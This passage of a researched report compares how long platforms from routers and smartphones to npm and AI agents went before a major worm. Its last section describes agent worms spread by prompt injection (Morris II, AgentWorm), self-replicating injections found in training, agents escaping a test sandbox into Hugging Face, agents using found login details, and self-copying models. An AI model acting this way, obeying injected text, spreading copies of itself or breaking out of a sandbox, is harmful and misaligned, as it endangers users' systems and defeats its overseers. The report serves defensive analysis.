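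Attackers can also infect devices without using passwords. The Justice Department alleges that KimWolf and JackSkid infected devices that a firewall would normally separate from the rest of the internet. A unique password would not have protected the German routers in 2016 either, because that attack used a software flaw.

### The lag and the warning time

| Starting point | Lag to Carna (2012) | Lag to Mirai (August or September 2016) |
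|---|---|---|
| Home routers spread with broadband, about 2000 | About 12 years | About 16 years |
| First release of a program built to infect routers, 2008 | About 4 years | About 8 years |

For Mirai, the eight-year lag is the more useful figure, though it is uncertain by several years.

The warning time was also about eight years if counted from Hydra, or about three and a half years if counted from early 2013, when Carna's creators published their results. Carna was a much more complete warning than the Xerox worms or the first Word macro virus. It showed that hundreds of thousands of devices were open to the same kind of attack Mirai later used, and that one program could reach them quickly. Threatpost reported that a researcher who analysed the Carna data found vulnerable devices from more than 2,000 makers, although just 15 companies had made hundreds of thousands of them. Manufacturers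 had heard warnings about default passwords long before Carna.

The owners and makers of infected devices had little reason to secure them. A camera used in an attack usually keeps working as a camera, so its owner has nothing to complain about and its maker loses no sales. Email worms, by contrast, flooded the mail servers of the companies they infected, which gave those companies a reason to act.

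### Why old devices stay exposed

Restarting a device removed Mirai but didn't change the factory password, so the device could soon be infected again. To fix the problem permanently, the owner had to change the password or install new software. Few owners knew there was a problem, and the devices often had no screen to show a warning. Antonakakis and colleagues point out that a researcher who finds a vulnerable camera usually cannot tell who owns it or how to contact them.

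Automatic updates can solve this while the maker still supports the product. Deutsche Telekom could send a fix to its customers' routers soon after the November attack, and by 10 December infections in the affected European networks had fallen back. But manufacturers eventually stop issuing updates, and the hardware may run for many years afterward. *Two device types account for more than 93% of targeted IoT attacks* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that attackers were still trying to exploit a 13-year-old flaw in Linksys routers. Old devices are also exposed to newer kinds of attack, including the model-driven worms that researchers have tested on connected devices.

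Internet providers can partly make up for this neglect. Ten networks accounted for 44% of Mirai's infections in September 2016, and infections in the largest, Telefónica Colombia, fell by 98.5% over the next five months. Antonakakis and colleagues took this drop as a sign that some operators had intervened. An AI agent that someone installs on a spare computer and forgets could stay exposed for as long as an old router.

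## Smartphones and software package registries: two long waits

Smartphones and npm, the largest software registry, each went more than a decade before a worm that plausibly counts as major, though the danger was publicly known for most of that time. Phone networks can block malicious messages, and a software registry can delete malicious files. Nobody could similarly protect the cameras and routers that Mirai infected.

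### Phone worms from Cabir to XX Shenqi

Cabir, found in June 2004, was the first worm to spread between smartphones. It infected phones running Symbian, then the leading smartphone system, and spread over Bluetooth, so it could reach only phones within a few metres. Even so, people had carried it to more than 20 countries by 2007. Scientific American's *Malware Goes Mobile* (2006) describes researchers taking four infected phones to a basement bomb shelter to study them, because the worm could spread to nearby phones as soon as they switched one on.

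Commwarrior, which followed in 2005, also sent itself by MMS, the service for texting pictures and sound, to the numbers in a victim's address book, so it could reach phones that were not nearby. In June 2007 Spanish police arrested a man suspected of creating 20 variants of Cabir and Commwarrior. Virus Bulletin's *Spanish mobile malware suspect arrested* (2007) reports that these variants had affected more than 115,000 phones. That is an average of under 6,000 phones per variant, so the case passes 100,000 phones only if all the variants count as one worm. Koobface also had many versions, but one group ran them as a single network. The Spanish case is better treated as borderline.

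The ikee worm of November 2009 was smaller in scope, since it could infect only iPhones whose owners had removed Apple's software restrictions and left a default password unchanged.

XX Shenqi, which spread among Android users in China in August 2014, has a much stronger claim to be the first major phone worm. It arrived as a text message from a contact, with a link to an app. Once installed, the app sent the link to everyone in the victim's address book and passed private information to its author. The author, a 19-year-old student, told police he had made it for fun and to show off his skills, according to Chen and Wu's *Student, 19, suspected in creation of cellphone virus* (2014). Police solved the case in 17 hours. China's three big phone networks intercepted over 10 million of the messages, according to China Daily's *New mobile phone virus under control* (2014).

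Estimates of the worm's reach vary by a factor of ten. The Chinese government's internet watchdog said it had attacked at least 100,000 users. Securelist's *Android Worm on Chinese Valentine's day* gives about 500,000 phones in six hours, and the police thought it might affect over a million. The worm reported to its author's phone by text, but that phone held only about 10,800 unread messages.

The number of messages XX Shenqi sent supports the larger infection figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Heart App Virus Slams 100,000 Android Phones* reports over 20 million messages. That is about 200 per phone if 100,000 phones were infected, which is a plausible number of contacts, but about 1,850 per phone if only 10,800 were, which is far more contacts than most people have. XX Shenqi was therefore probably a major worm, which would mean smartphones are not a censored case.

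### The 9.5% threshold

Wang, González and colleagues (2009) argued in *Understanding the spreading patterns of mobile phone viruses* that phone viruses worked well enough to cause a large outbreak, but none had yet done so because no smartphone operating system had enough users. XX Shenqi appeared five years later.

They used anonymous billing records from one mobile phone company, which showed who called whom and which phone mast was nearest each time a customer used a phone. From these records they simulated two kinds of virus.

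The simulated MMS virus waited two minutes on each newly infected phone, then sent itself to everyone the owner had been in touch with over a month. The Bluetooth virus could infect only phones within 10 metres. The researchers modelled its spread within each mast's area using a standard epidemic equation, dI/dt = βSI/N, where I is the number of infected phones, S is the number still vulnerable and N is their sum. The rate β rises with the number of vulnerable phones in range. When an infected customer moved to another mast's area, the virus began spreading there too.

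A virus written for one operating system cannot run on another, so its spread depended crucially on that system's share of all phones, counting ordinary phones as well as smartphones. Bluetooth viruses eventually reached every vulnerable phone, but this took several months when the system's share was 1%. At 30%, they infected 85% of vulnerable phones within a few hours.

In Wang and colleagues' model, an MMS virus finishes spreading within hours whatever the market share of the operating system it infects, but that share determines how many phones it reaches. If few people have the vulnerable system, most of a victim's contacts cannot catch the virus, and it dies out in a small cluster of friends. As the share grows, these clusters join up. In the model, a large connected cluster first appears when the system runs on about 9.5% of all phones, and a major MMS outbreak is impossible below that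 share.

In a simpler calculation, an outbreak grows only if each infected phone passes the virus to more than one other on average. At a share of 9.5%, that takes between 10 and 11 further contacts per person, since 0.095 × 10.5 is about 1. Even above the threshold, a virus may reach only some of a system's phones. In the paper's example, a small piece of the call network, it could reach at most 6% of the phones on a system with a 25% share, but 80% of those on a system with a 75% share.

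In 2009 smartphones made up less than 5% of all phones. Symbian ran on 64% of those smartphones, or about 3% of all phones, far below the threshold. Wang and colleagues predicted that no system below the threshold would have a major outbreak, and that viruses would become a serious threat once a system passed it.

The negative half of the prediction has held up. The Spanish case doesn't contradict it, because Cabir and Commwarrior could spread by Bluetooth, which has no market-share threshold. The positive half has held up less well. By 2014 Android had over 90% of the Chinese market, according to China Daily (2014), and XX Shenqi did break out. But the outbreak was over within days, and nothing similar followed on the scale that the model allowed, although Android and iOS came to run nearly all the world's phones. Researchers were slow to notice even that outbreak. *A survey of results on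 mobile phone datasets analysis* (2015) still reported that no real outbreak had occurred and repeated the market-share explanation.

One reason for the shortfall is that the simulated virus infected every vulnerable phone it reached, whereas XX Shenqi needed people to install an app. For an app like this to spread widely, the operating system's market share multiplied by the proportion of recipients who install it must exceed 9.5%. Even if 90% of phones were vulnerable, more than one recipient in ten would have to install the app. Real address books are longer than the simulated ones, which lowers this threshold, as it did for instant messaging worms. A large outbreak requires sufficient market share, but that share is not enough to predict one.

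### App review, isolation and updates

Apple and Google check apps before listing them in their stores. These checks did nothing against XX Shenqi, because victims installed it from a link, which Android permits. Apple has made that much harder on iPhones, and ikee infected only phones whose owners had removed Apple's restrictions. The iPhone appears never to have had a major worm in more than 19 years on sale, even in countries where it makes up far more than 9.5% of phones. This is modest evidence that controlling what people can install works against worms. The evidence would be stronger if anyone had separated the effect of app review from that of Apple's other defences.

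Phones also isolate apps, so one app normally cannot read another's data or alter the system. This limits the damage an app can do, but a worm may not need to bypass it to spread. XX Shenqi needed only the address book and text messages, which people routinely let apps use. A worm inside a messaging app already has a contact list and a way to send messages.

*WeWorm* (September 2026), from the California security company Calif, describes a worm that spreads through calls on WeChat, the Chinese messaging and payments app. The worm took over a contact's WeChat account while the phone was still ringing, so the owner did not have to answer. Taking full control of the phone would have required further flaws, but the worm needed only the account to call the next victim. Calif demonstrated this on three of its own phones. WeWorm has not spread in the wild, so it does not affect the lag.

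AI did much of the work on the WeChat worm. *Researchers Build WeChat Zero-Click Worm Hijacking Phones via Calls* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Calif found the flaw with a combination of language models, some of them openly available. The company says its team took about two days to find the flaw and write the first working attack, then another week to build the worm. It estimates that a project like this used to take a larger team months. It also calculates that the worm could have compromised over a billion phones or accounts. Nobody has tested that figure, and Tencent, which runs WeChat, could have intervened long before a worm spread that widely.

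WeWorm is also the best recent test of updates as a defence. Calif reported the flaw on 24 July. Tencent released repaired versions of the app on 21 August, and by 28 August it had blocked the attack on its own servers, which protected even people who had not updated. Five weeks is quick enough to fix a flaw that only friendly researchers know about, but far too slow for a worm already spreading from phone to phone in seconds. A company would presumably move faster in an emergency. Calif concludes that AI favours defenders as long as they are paying attention, and WeWorm fits that view, but only because the people who found the flaw chose to report it.

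Of the three defences, restrictions on installing apps are best supported by evidence. But none of the three fully explains why Android went so long without a major worm, since its users can install apps from a link and many of its phones stop receiving updates. Central filtering of messages and the need for a victim's cooperation probably did more to prevent one.

### What npm is and why one theft spreads

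Software developers build most programs partly from packages, which are ready-made pieces of code they download from public registries. npm opened in about 2010 and serves developers who use JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. It is the largest registry in the world, with over 30,000 packages published each day, according to GitHub, the code-hosting company that now runs it.

Most packages depend on others, so a developer who installs one may get dozens. The small storage package keyv has 154 million downloads a week, and 1,703 other packages use it. The people who maintain packages often look after several. Anyone who steals a maintainer's publishing credentials can release new versions of all of that maintainer's packages, which many projects will download automatically. Packages can run scripts while they install, so a malicious one can search the computer for the next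 maintainer's credentials.

### The warning of March 2016

On 26 March 2016, the team founded after the Morris worm, now called CERT/CC, warned in *npm fails to restrict the actions of malicious npm packages* that an attacker might be able to create a worm that spread across most of npm. The team said it knew of no practical solution. The researcher Sam Saccone had sent npm a working demonstration on 4 January. Four days later, npm replied that the feature was working as intended and that it had no plans to change it for the moment.

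npm had a serious argument. Many legitimate packages need installation scripts, and no automatic check can reliably predict what an arbitrary program will do. It therefore chose to rely on fast reaction. It could halt all publishing at once without stopping downloads, and could then remove infected packages. In npm's *Package install scripts vulnerability*, it also told users plainly that it could not guarantee the safety of what was on the registry.

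That decision looked sound for nine years. Attackers used installation scripts to steal from developers, and CERT/CC later cited a 2018 attack as an example, but no worm spread through the registry.

### Shai-Hulud, September and November 2025

The wait ended with Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread through stolen maintainer accounts, the route described in the 2016 warning, and also collected credentials for cloud services. GitHub learned of it on 14 September 2025. It removed more than 500 infected packages and blocked uploads that contained known traces of the worm, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025). Affected packages included those of the security company CrowdStrike, according to CERT/CC's *NPM supply chain compromise exposes challenges to securing the ecosystem* (2025).

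npm's emergency measures therefore worked roughly as it had promised in 2016. What they could not do was take back the stolen credentials. CISA's *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, urged organisations to replace all developer credentials immediately. GitHub's *Strengthening supply chain security* (2025) points out that an attacker who saves some of the stolen credentials can start a new outbreak weeks or months later.

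A second wave came in November. The security company Datadog counted 796 infected packages with more than 20 million weekly downloads between them, a figure cited in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). This version had no central server that defenders could shut down. It could destroy a user's files if it failed both to spread and to send out stolen data, but Datadog's analysis does not show how often that happened.

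GitHub had promised in September to limit publishing credentials to seven days and to require stronger login checks, but it was introducing the changes gradually to avoid disrupting developers. After the second wave, it also planned to hold new versions until a maintainer approved them. That option became available in May 2026, and maintainers have to opt in.

### The waves of 2026

By October 2026, worms on npm had become common enough for a commentary to be titled *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026). Trent lists several waves called Mini Shai-Hulud, then ChainDrop and an attack on the Tensorlake package.

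The ChainDrop worm, in early August, was the largest. A Russian-language report, *Новый червь ChainDrop поразил более 400 NPM-пакетов* (2026), lists 2,212 malicious releases of 444 packages, including keyv. The security company Aikido counted over 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. The figure in the headline of Muncaster (2026), *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*, measures the packages' normal traffic, most of which would have been for clean versions. Almost all of it comes from the three most popular packages, which together have about 450 million downloads a week, or nearly two billion a month.

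ChainDrop also got around "trusted publishing", a defence that GitHub had recommended. It lets a project's automated release system publish without a stored password, so there is less to steal. The attackers took over keyv's release system and published through it. They sent the worm its instructions over the public Ethereum blockchain, which no company or police force can seize the way the authorities seized Aisuru's servers.

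Smaller outbreaks followed. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September Aikido found an older version of Shai-Hulud in four package releases after a gap of 111 days. Later that month a worm struck npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, at the same time. On 8 October an infected version of Tensorlake appeared, and npm withdrew it. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports that the infected version would delete the user's files if the owner cancelled the stolen credentials, which is normally the first thing a victim should do.

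The later waves also targeted AI coding tools. ChainDrop altered the settings files of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, two AI coding assistants, to stay on infected computers. The Tensorlake worm looked for Claude settings alongside cloud credentials. GitHub, CISA and CERT/CC do not mention such targeting in their accounts of the first wave. No language model seems to have directed the spread of any of these outbreaks, so they were ordinary worms on an old platform. They are still relevant to AI agents because a coding agent installs packages on its user's behalf and often has access to the same credentials. Attackers have also directly compromised a coding agent, Cline.

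In June 2026 GitHub announced that the next major version of npm would turn off installation scripts by default, reversing the 2016 decision. GitHub's update tool now also waits three days before suggesting a new release, which gives scanners time to find malicious code. Both changes should slow a worm, but attackers have already begun to adapt. According to *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI* (Antipov, 2026), the September worm on npm and PyPI started only when someone ran the infected code in the normal way, so blocking installation scripts would not have stopped it.

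### The two lags

Whether Shai-Hulud was a major worm is a matter of judgement, because the published counts cover packages, not infected machines. The packages in the November wave normally had about 120,000 downloads an hour, and ChainDrop's three largest had about 2.7 million. Many of those are repeat downloads by automated systems, and many projects stay on older versions. Even so, ChainDrop would have passed 100,000 machines if one in 27 downloads during a single hour had installed an infected version on a new machine. The first wave is a good enough endpoint, because counting from August 2026 instead of September 2025 would lengthen the lag of about 15 years by only 11 months.

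| Platform | Starting point | First major worm | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | First phones of the type Cabir infected, 2002 | XX Shenqi, August 2014 | About 12 years |
| Smartphones | Same, if the Spanish case counts | Cabir and Commwarrior variants, by June 2007 | About 5 years |
| Smartphones | Wide use, after 2009 (under 5% of phones that year) | XX Shenqi, August 2014 | At most about 5 years |
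| Android alone | First Android phone, October 2008 | XX Shenqi, August 2014 | 5 years 9 months |
| npm | Opening, about 2010 | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | About 15 years |
| npm | Wide use, by March 2016 at the latest | Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | At least 9 years 6 months |

In March 2016, CERT/CC noted that most JavaScript projects of the relevant kind used the npm registry, so that month is the latest reasonable adoption date for npm. The public warning came the same month, nine and a half years before npm's first major worm. For phones, the time from warning to worm was about ten years, counting from Cabir. If iPhones were a separate platform, they would be a censored case, meaning that they have not yet had a major worm.

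By August 2025, npm had gone about 15 years without a worm. A common rule of thumb puts the chance of a first event in the coming year at 1/(n + 2) after n quiet years, or about 6% in this case. The arrival of Shai-Hulud alone does not prove that estimate wrong, but at least six outbreaks occurred within 13 months, and the weakness behind the first had been public since 2016. The quiet years reflected how little attackers had tried, and their level of effort could change much faster than the registry could.

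## AI agents: demonstrations and incidents up to December 2026

npm went about 15 years without a worm, whereas the first AI agents are less than four years old. Researchers have already made worms spread from agent to agent in the laboratory, and agents under test have broken into real systems. No public account so far describes a worm spreading between agents in the wild.

### Three possible starting dates

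Auto-GPT, released in March 2023, was one of the first programs to let a language model plan a task and carry it out with tools. That month is a reasonable launch date for AI agents. But most agents then were experiments that worked alone, so a worm would have had almost no way to spread.

Coding agents, which edit files and run programs for software developers, came into wide use in 2025, so that year is a possible adoption date. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) calls them the most common example of several agents working together. But such a team normally works on one project for one owner, so a worm could spread through the whole team and still have no direct route to anyone else's agents.

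OpenClaw opened that route in early 2026. It is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, where it can run commands, browse the web, manage files and send messages over more than 50 services. OpenClaw agents meet other people's agents in group chats and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites the project's own figure of more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. The project also had over 300,000 stars on GitHub, but a star is a bookmark, and people can star a program without installing it.

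Melissa spread only once the same computers could both open infected documents and mail them out. Early 2026 is the closest match to that point for AI agents, but it is a weak adoption date. AIM alone had 18.1 million American users in the month used as the adoption date for instant messaging, so by that standard, agents that talk to strangers' agents may not be in wide use yet.

A worm that infected every OpenClaw agent active in April would have caused well under 100,000 infections, so it would have been major only if it had forced many organisations or a widely used service offline, as the Morris worm did. A worm in a popular email assistant could exceed 100,000 infections.

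### From Morris II to AgentWorm

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) describes how Morris II, a worm demonstrated in 2024, spread by email between AI assistants that look up stored messages when they write a reply. An assistant that read an infected email leaked data and forwarded the infection to the next assistant. The same review covers Agent Smith, a simulation of up to one million agents in which a single image spread to almost all of them as they talked in pairs.

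Zhang and colleagues object that the Morris II tests used simplified assistants in an artificial setting, and that an infection lasted only while the assistant kept retrieving the infected message. They present their own AgentWorm, from March 2026, as the first worm shown to work on a widely used agent system. The difference is real, though they have an interest in stressing it. They ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated private network and tried to infect them through web pages, add-ons from OpenClaw's public marketplace, and direct messages from other agents.

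A trial succeeded only if the infection survived a restart, carried out a harmful test command and appeared in the agent's later messages to others. Of the 2,250 trials with five language models, 63% succeeded, counting up to three attempts on each target. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5. All five were open-weight models, which anyone can download, and none came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

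Marketplace add-ons were the most reliable channel, succeeding 82% of the time, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. As with npm, anyone can publish to the marketplace. Each add-on first goes through an automated malware scan, and an agent that installs one gives it the agent's own powers over the computer.

In separate tests of longer chains, capped at five steps, infections passed on through add-ons travelled 4.8 steps on average. Those passed on as direct messages averaged three, because each agent reworded the text and the instruction gradually weakened. An adapted version of the attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials on Hermes Agent, a separately developed system, compared with 91% for the same model and channel on OpenClaw. Hermes scans add-ons before installing them, which reduced the success rate but did not stop the worm.

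### How far AgentWorm might spread

Zhang and colleagues used these results to model an outbreak among 40,000 agents, each interacting with five others per round. At a success rate of 63%, the first infected agent would infect about three more (5 × 0.63 = 3.15). In the model, owners clean a fixed share of infected agents each round, and the outbreak levels off once cleaning keeps pace with new infections.

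The infected share then settles at 1 − c/b, where b = ln(1 + 5p) is the rate of spread for a success rate p, and c = −ln(1 − g) is the rate of cleaning when owners clean a share g of infected agents in each round. If owners clean half of the infected agents in each round, 37% of agents stay infected with the most resistant model (p = 0.40, so b is about 1.10 and c about 0.69) and 58% with the least resistant. If owners clean only 5%, at least 95% of agents stay infected with any of the models. The worm dies out if each agent deals with only one other per round and owners clean half of the infected agents.

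This projection is better read as a worst case, because it assumes that every agent has default settings and that laboratory success rates hold elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues accept that real outbreaks would be slower, since people might notice odd requests in a group chat and other messages would compete for an agent's attention.

The model also treats a cleaned agent as just as vulnerable as before. Owners might change their settings after an infection, and messaging services could block the worm's messages, as MSN did in 2005. But OpenClaw runs on its owners' computers, so, as with the routers that Mirai infected, nobody can repair every copy at once.

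### What OpenAI found in training

OpenAI made its discovery while trying to make its own models harder to attack. The company built GPT-Red, a model that invents attacks on other models, and used it while training GPT-5.6. Cross dates the first self-replicating prompt injection to 27 June 2026, about three months before OpenAI disclosed it.

OpenAI published examples of agents reproducing attack text in cases involving email, files and the workplace messaging service Slack. The email and file cases used experimental models based on GPT-5.4-mini, and the Slack case used GPT-5.5. In one simulation, an agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the attack into a file. In another, an agent removed a security check from a program's build process. Because each example shows only a single agent reproducing the text, and not a chain of agents passing it on, AgentWorm is stronger evidence that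 an infection can keep spreading.

OpenAI said it had seen no sign of these attacks in any real security incident, or anywhere else outside its training environments, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026). That statement covers only what OpenAI could observe, so it can't be used to judge agents that run on other companies' models.

OpenAI's results came from simulations, but this is only limited reassurance, because at least one attack practised in simulation has worked on a real agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-Red practised on a simulated vending machine agent and then attacked the real one, which ran a machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and cancel another customer's order, though the attack did not copy itself.

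### Training, warnings and sandboxes

OpenAI's main response is to train future models against self-replicating injections. It trains GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models. GPT-Red is rewarded when an attack works, and the defenders when they resist an attack and still finish their original task. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks. OpenAI then uses those attacks to train the models it releases. It has now added self-copying to GPT-Red's goals.

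The method has worked well against prompt injections in general. In a set of test scenarios, GPT-Red found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, failed on 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. If self-replicating injections succeeded at the same rate, an infected agent would have to reach about 2,000 others, on average, to infect one.

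The 0.05% measures GPT-5.6's resistance to an attacker whose methods it met in training. Nobody has shown that this resistance extends to other attackers, who might find new methods. CBINEWS suggests that such training could teach models to carry out attacks less visibly, but offers no evidence that this has happened. Training also protects only the people who use the trained model, and OpenClaw users can choose from many other models.

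Warning the agent is a much easier defence. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested this with "mind viruses", ideas or goals that spread because agents that adopt them pass them on. In one of their two settings, six agents worked on a shared coding project. One started with the idea in its instructions and could only message the others. The researchers counted an agent as infected only if its notes to itself clearly promoted the idea at the end.

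Harmless ideas spread among most of the models tested. In one run, coding agents that had adopted a concern for whales set up a project to preserve whale sounds. A belief that AI should dominate people spread among agents running DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. In one case, infected agents abandoned their assigned work and began probing the system they were running on. When the first agent could reach only one other, the idea usually did not spread beyond that agent.

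Adding a brief warning about such ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune, even to messages the researchers had selected for how well they spread. They concluded that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk.

Warnings were much less effective against AgentWorm. Zhang and colleagues tested three, based on advice that OpenClaw users already share, on four of their five models. Without a warning, the worm succeeded in 65% of trials. General advice to be careful reduced that to 55%, and telling the agent to treat outside content as information rather than instructions reduced it to 53%. Explicitly forbidding the agent to change its own settings at someone else's request reduced it to 37%.

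The two studies used different models, but the kind of attack probably explains much of the gap between their results. A mind virus has to persuade an agent to adopt a cause, which a warned agent can recognise. AgentWorm looked like routine setup advice, and once an agent had saved the infected text among its own instructions, it gave that text as much authority as the warning. A short warning is therefore worth including, but its success against mind viruses is weak evidence that it would stop an attack disguised as ordinary work.

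The most effective defence against AgentWorm was a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose contents disappear when the session ends. An attacker could still mislead an agent inside one, but the agent could not make a lasting change to its own settings. The attack's success rate fell to zero on all four models tested. Restricting the commands an agent could run stopped the harmful test commands, but agents still caught the infection and passed it on at almost the usual rate.

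OpenClaw includes a sandbox, but users have to turn it on. Zhang and colleagues examined 104 public configuration files on GitHub and found the sandbox enabled in none of the 82 readable ones. The sample is small, and people who publish their settings may not be typical. Only 14 files came from active deployments. Finding no sandbox among 36 backups of users' settings is compatible with up to about 10% of such settings having it enabled. Even so, most OpenClaw agents probably run without one.

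Of those 36 users, 29 required a login to reach the agent, so most had thought about security. A login keeps strangers from controlling the agent directly, but it doesn't block infected text in a message the agent is supposed to read. Inconvenience also discourages stricter settings. One user reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving the agent's commands, and then relaxed the controls. Microsoft had the same problem with its optional block on Word macros.

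### Model-driven worms and weak targets

Model-driven worms attack ordinary computers, so even a major one would not count as the first major worm for AI agents. Research groups published three demonstrations of model-driven worms between May and October 2026. A fair criticism of all three is that their targets were easier to attack than real ones.

In May, Palisade Research, a group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reported that an Anthropic model copied itself to another computer in 81% of attempts. According to the website Live in the Future, every target ran a web application with a flaw that a competent administrator would have fixed. The targets also had chips powerful enough to run the model, and no person reviewed the agents' commands. Palisade had told its agents to replicate, so Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* is misleading when it compares the result with studies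 in which models resisted being shut down.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* describes a prototype worm built by a team based mainly at the University of Toronto. The worm ran on an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics chip. The team tested it 15 times, for seven days each, on a network of 33 machines that included Linux servers, Windows computers and connected devices. On average, it gained full control of about 23 machines and copied itself to about 20, or 62% of the network. Some copies were seven generations removed from the original.

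The team had given the machines known weaknesses and connected them in what it called a worst-case layout, without the internal barriers that many organisations use. Even basic barriers would have limited the worm's reach considerably. The prototype discovered no new flaws, and the team deliberately gave it no means of hiding.

The Toronto worm was also slow, taking about five days to reach half the network, which implies that it doubled roughly every 30 hours. Mirai initially doubled every 75 minutes. The Toronto worm needed hundreds of calls to its language model for each target, so defenders would have had far more time to notice it, although faster chips and more efficient models will shorten that time.

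The team's main argument for taking the worm seriously is that no single repair can stop it. The Morris worm and Mirai each relied on a short list of weaknesses, while this one looked for whatever weakness each machine had. It also exploited three flaws that became public only after its model's training had ended. No AI company could have cut it off, because it ran its model on the machines it had taken over. *'You can't patch your way out of it'* (Page, 2026) notes that not every expert saw a reason to panic. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen, 2026) reports that the worm's creators think the prototype could help people prepare.

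Anthropic's report of 12 October concerned a worm that carries its own language model. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) found that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests. Smaller models could do many individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2's ability by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

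According to *Claude团队又搞事*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, GLM-5.2 tried to spread a model to eight machines on an isolated network. It reached all eight in four of five runs and seven in the other. But it installed a smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, so the test did not show a small model spreading on its own. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps.

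Zhou and Freeman were especially interested in cheap devices that nobody maintains, such as unbranded Android television boxes. They set up 15 boxes themselves, costing $55 each, to run one mid-sized model together. The model produced only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a 1,000-token response would take about 43 minutes. They therefore expect a worm running on such devices to double over days rather than minutes, though it would be hard to shut down because it would have no central server.

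Because the experiments used weak targets, none of these success rates can be applied to real networks. A worm that copies itself to 62% of machines with known flaws will reach a far smaller share of well-maintained ones. But earlier worms did not need most machines to be vulnerable. Mirai controlled about one connected device in 10,000, and WannaCry, a worm that disrupted Britain's National Health Service in 2017, used a flaw that had had a patch available for months. The three experiments are good evidence that a language model can direct each step of a worm's spread, but they can't reliably be used to estimate how far such a worm would get.

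### Agents in real security incidents

The most serious incidents of 2026 began during tests. In July, agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Cross, the intrusion lasted about four and a half days before defenders contained it, and investigators recovered a record of about 17,600 actions.

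Anthropic disclosed a similar problem that month. It had told its models that they were in a simulated environment without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with the company running the evaluation, the environment was online, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Both companies were testing models without the extra safeguards they apply to public versions.

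These incidents show that agents can break into real systems without anyone intending it, and that one intrusion can last for days. Neither account describes an agent copying itself onto the systems it entered or infecting other agents, as a worm would.

Other cases involved only part of what a worm needs. In September the security company Zenity Labs disclosed three flaws in Agentforce, Salesforce's agent system for businesses. An attacker could have placed hidden instructions in a sales enquiry form and used them to steal customer records without anyone clicking on anything. Salesforce had fixed all three flaws by 19 August. They gave an outsider a way to control an agent, but the disclosure did not involve an infection that spread between agents.

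OpenAI also confirmed in September that its agents had collected public data from two US government websites in unintended ways. On the Census Bureau's site, they used login details they had found online. The agents' behaviour was unauthorised, but again they did not copy themselves.

The compromise of the coding agent Cline was a software supply-chain attack, not a worm. Worms on npm, such as ChainDrop, did spread on their own, but they would have worked even if no developer had used an AI agent, so they count as npm worms rather than AI agent worms.

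### No confirmed worm in the wild

None of these events meets the definition of a worm among AI agents in the wild. Morris II, AgentWorm and OpenAI's injections copied themselves only in tests. The agents that entered Hugging Face's systems did so in the wild, but there is no sign that they copied themselves. So AI agents have not had a major worm either, and for now they are a censored case.

| Starting point | Date | Time without a major worm, to early December 2026 |
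|---|---|---|
| First tool-using agents | March 2023 | About 3 years 8 months |
| Wide use of coding agents | 2025 | 1 to 2 years |
| OpenClaw and Moltbook | Early 2026 | Less than 1 year |

The absence of a major worm is the more certain finding. Someone would almost certainly have noticed 100,000 infected agents or many organisations going offline. A small outbreak is much easier to miss. Experts missed the AIM worm of July 2001, for example. Agents running on their owners' computers have no single operator watching for repeated messages, and an owner might mistake an infected agent's odd behaviour for an ordinary error.

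Defenders have had about 2 years and 9 months of warning since Morris II appeared in March 2024. Like the Xerox worms, Morris II was an incomplete warning, because it ran on simplified assistants. AgentWorm, about nine months ago, was a much more complete warning because it used software that tens of thousands of people had already installed.

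## The lags compared

Across eight platforms, the first major worm came two to sixteen years after launch, though instant messaging never clearly had one. In the table below, MySpace represents social networks, and Google's account permissions have their own row.

| Platform | Launch date | Adoption date | First demonstration or warning | First worm in the wild | First major worm | Click needed? | Who could stop it |
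|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early internet | January 1983 | Early 1987 | March 1982, Xerox worms | November 1988 | Morris, November 1988 | No | Each site for itself |
| Word and email | Late 1989 | Early 1996 | December 1994, first macro virus | Summer 1995, Concept | Melissa, March 1999 | Yes | Each organisation, at its mail server |
| Instant messaging | 1996 | August 1999 | August 2001, experts' warnings | May 2001, Hello | None confirmed by November 2010 | Usually | The service's operator |
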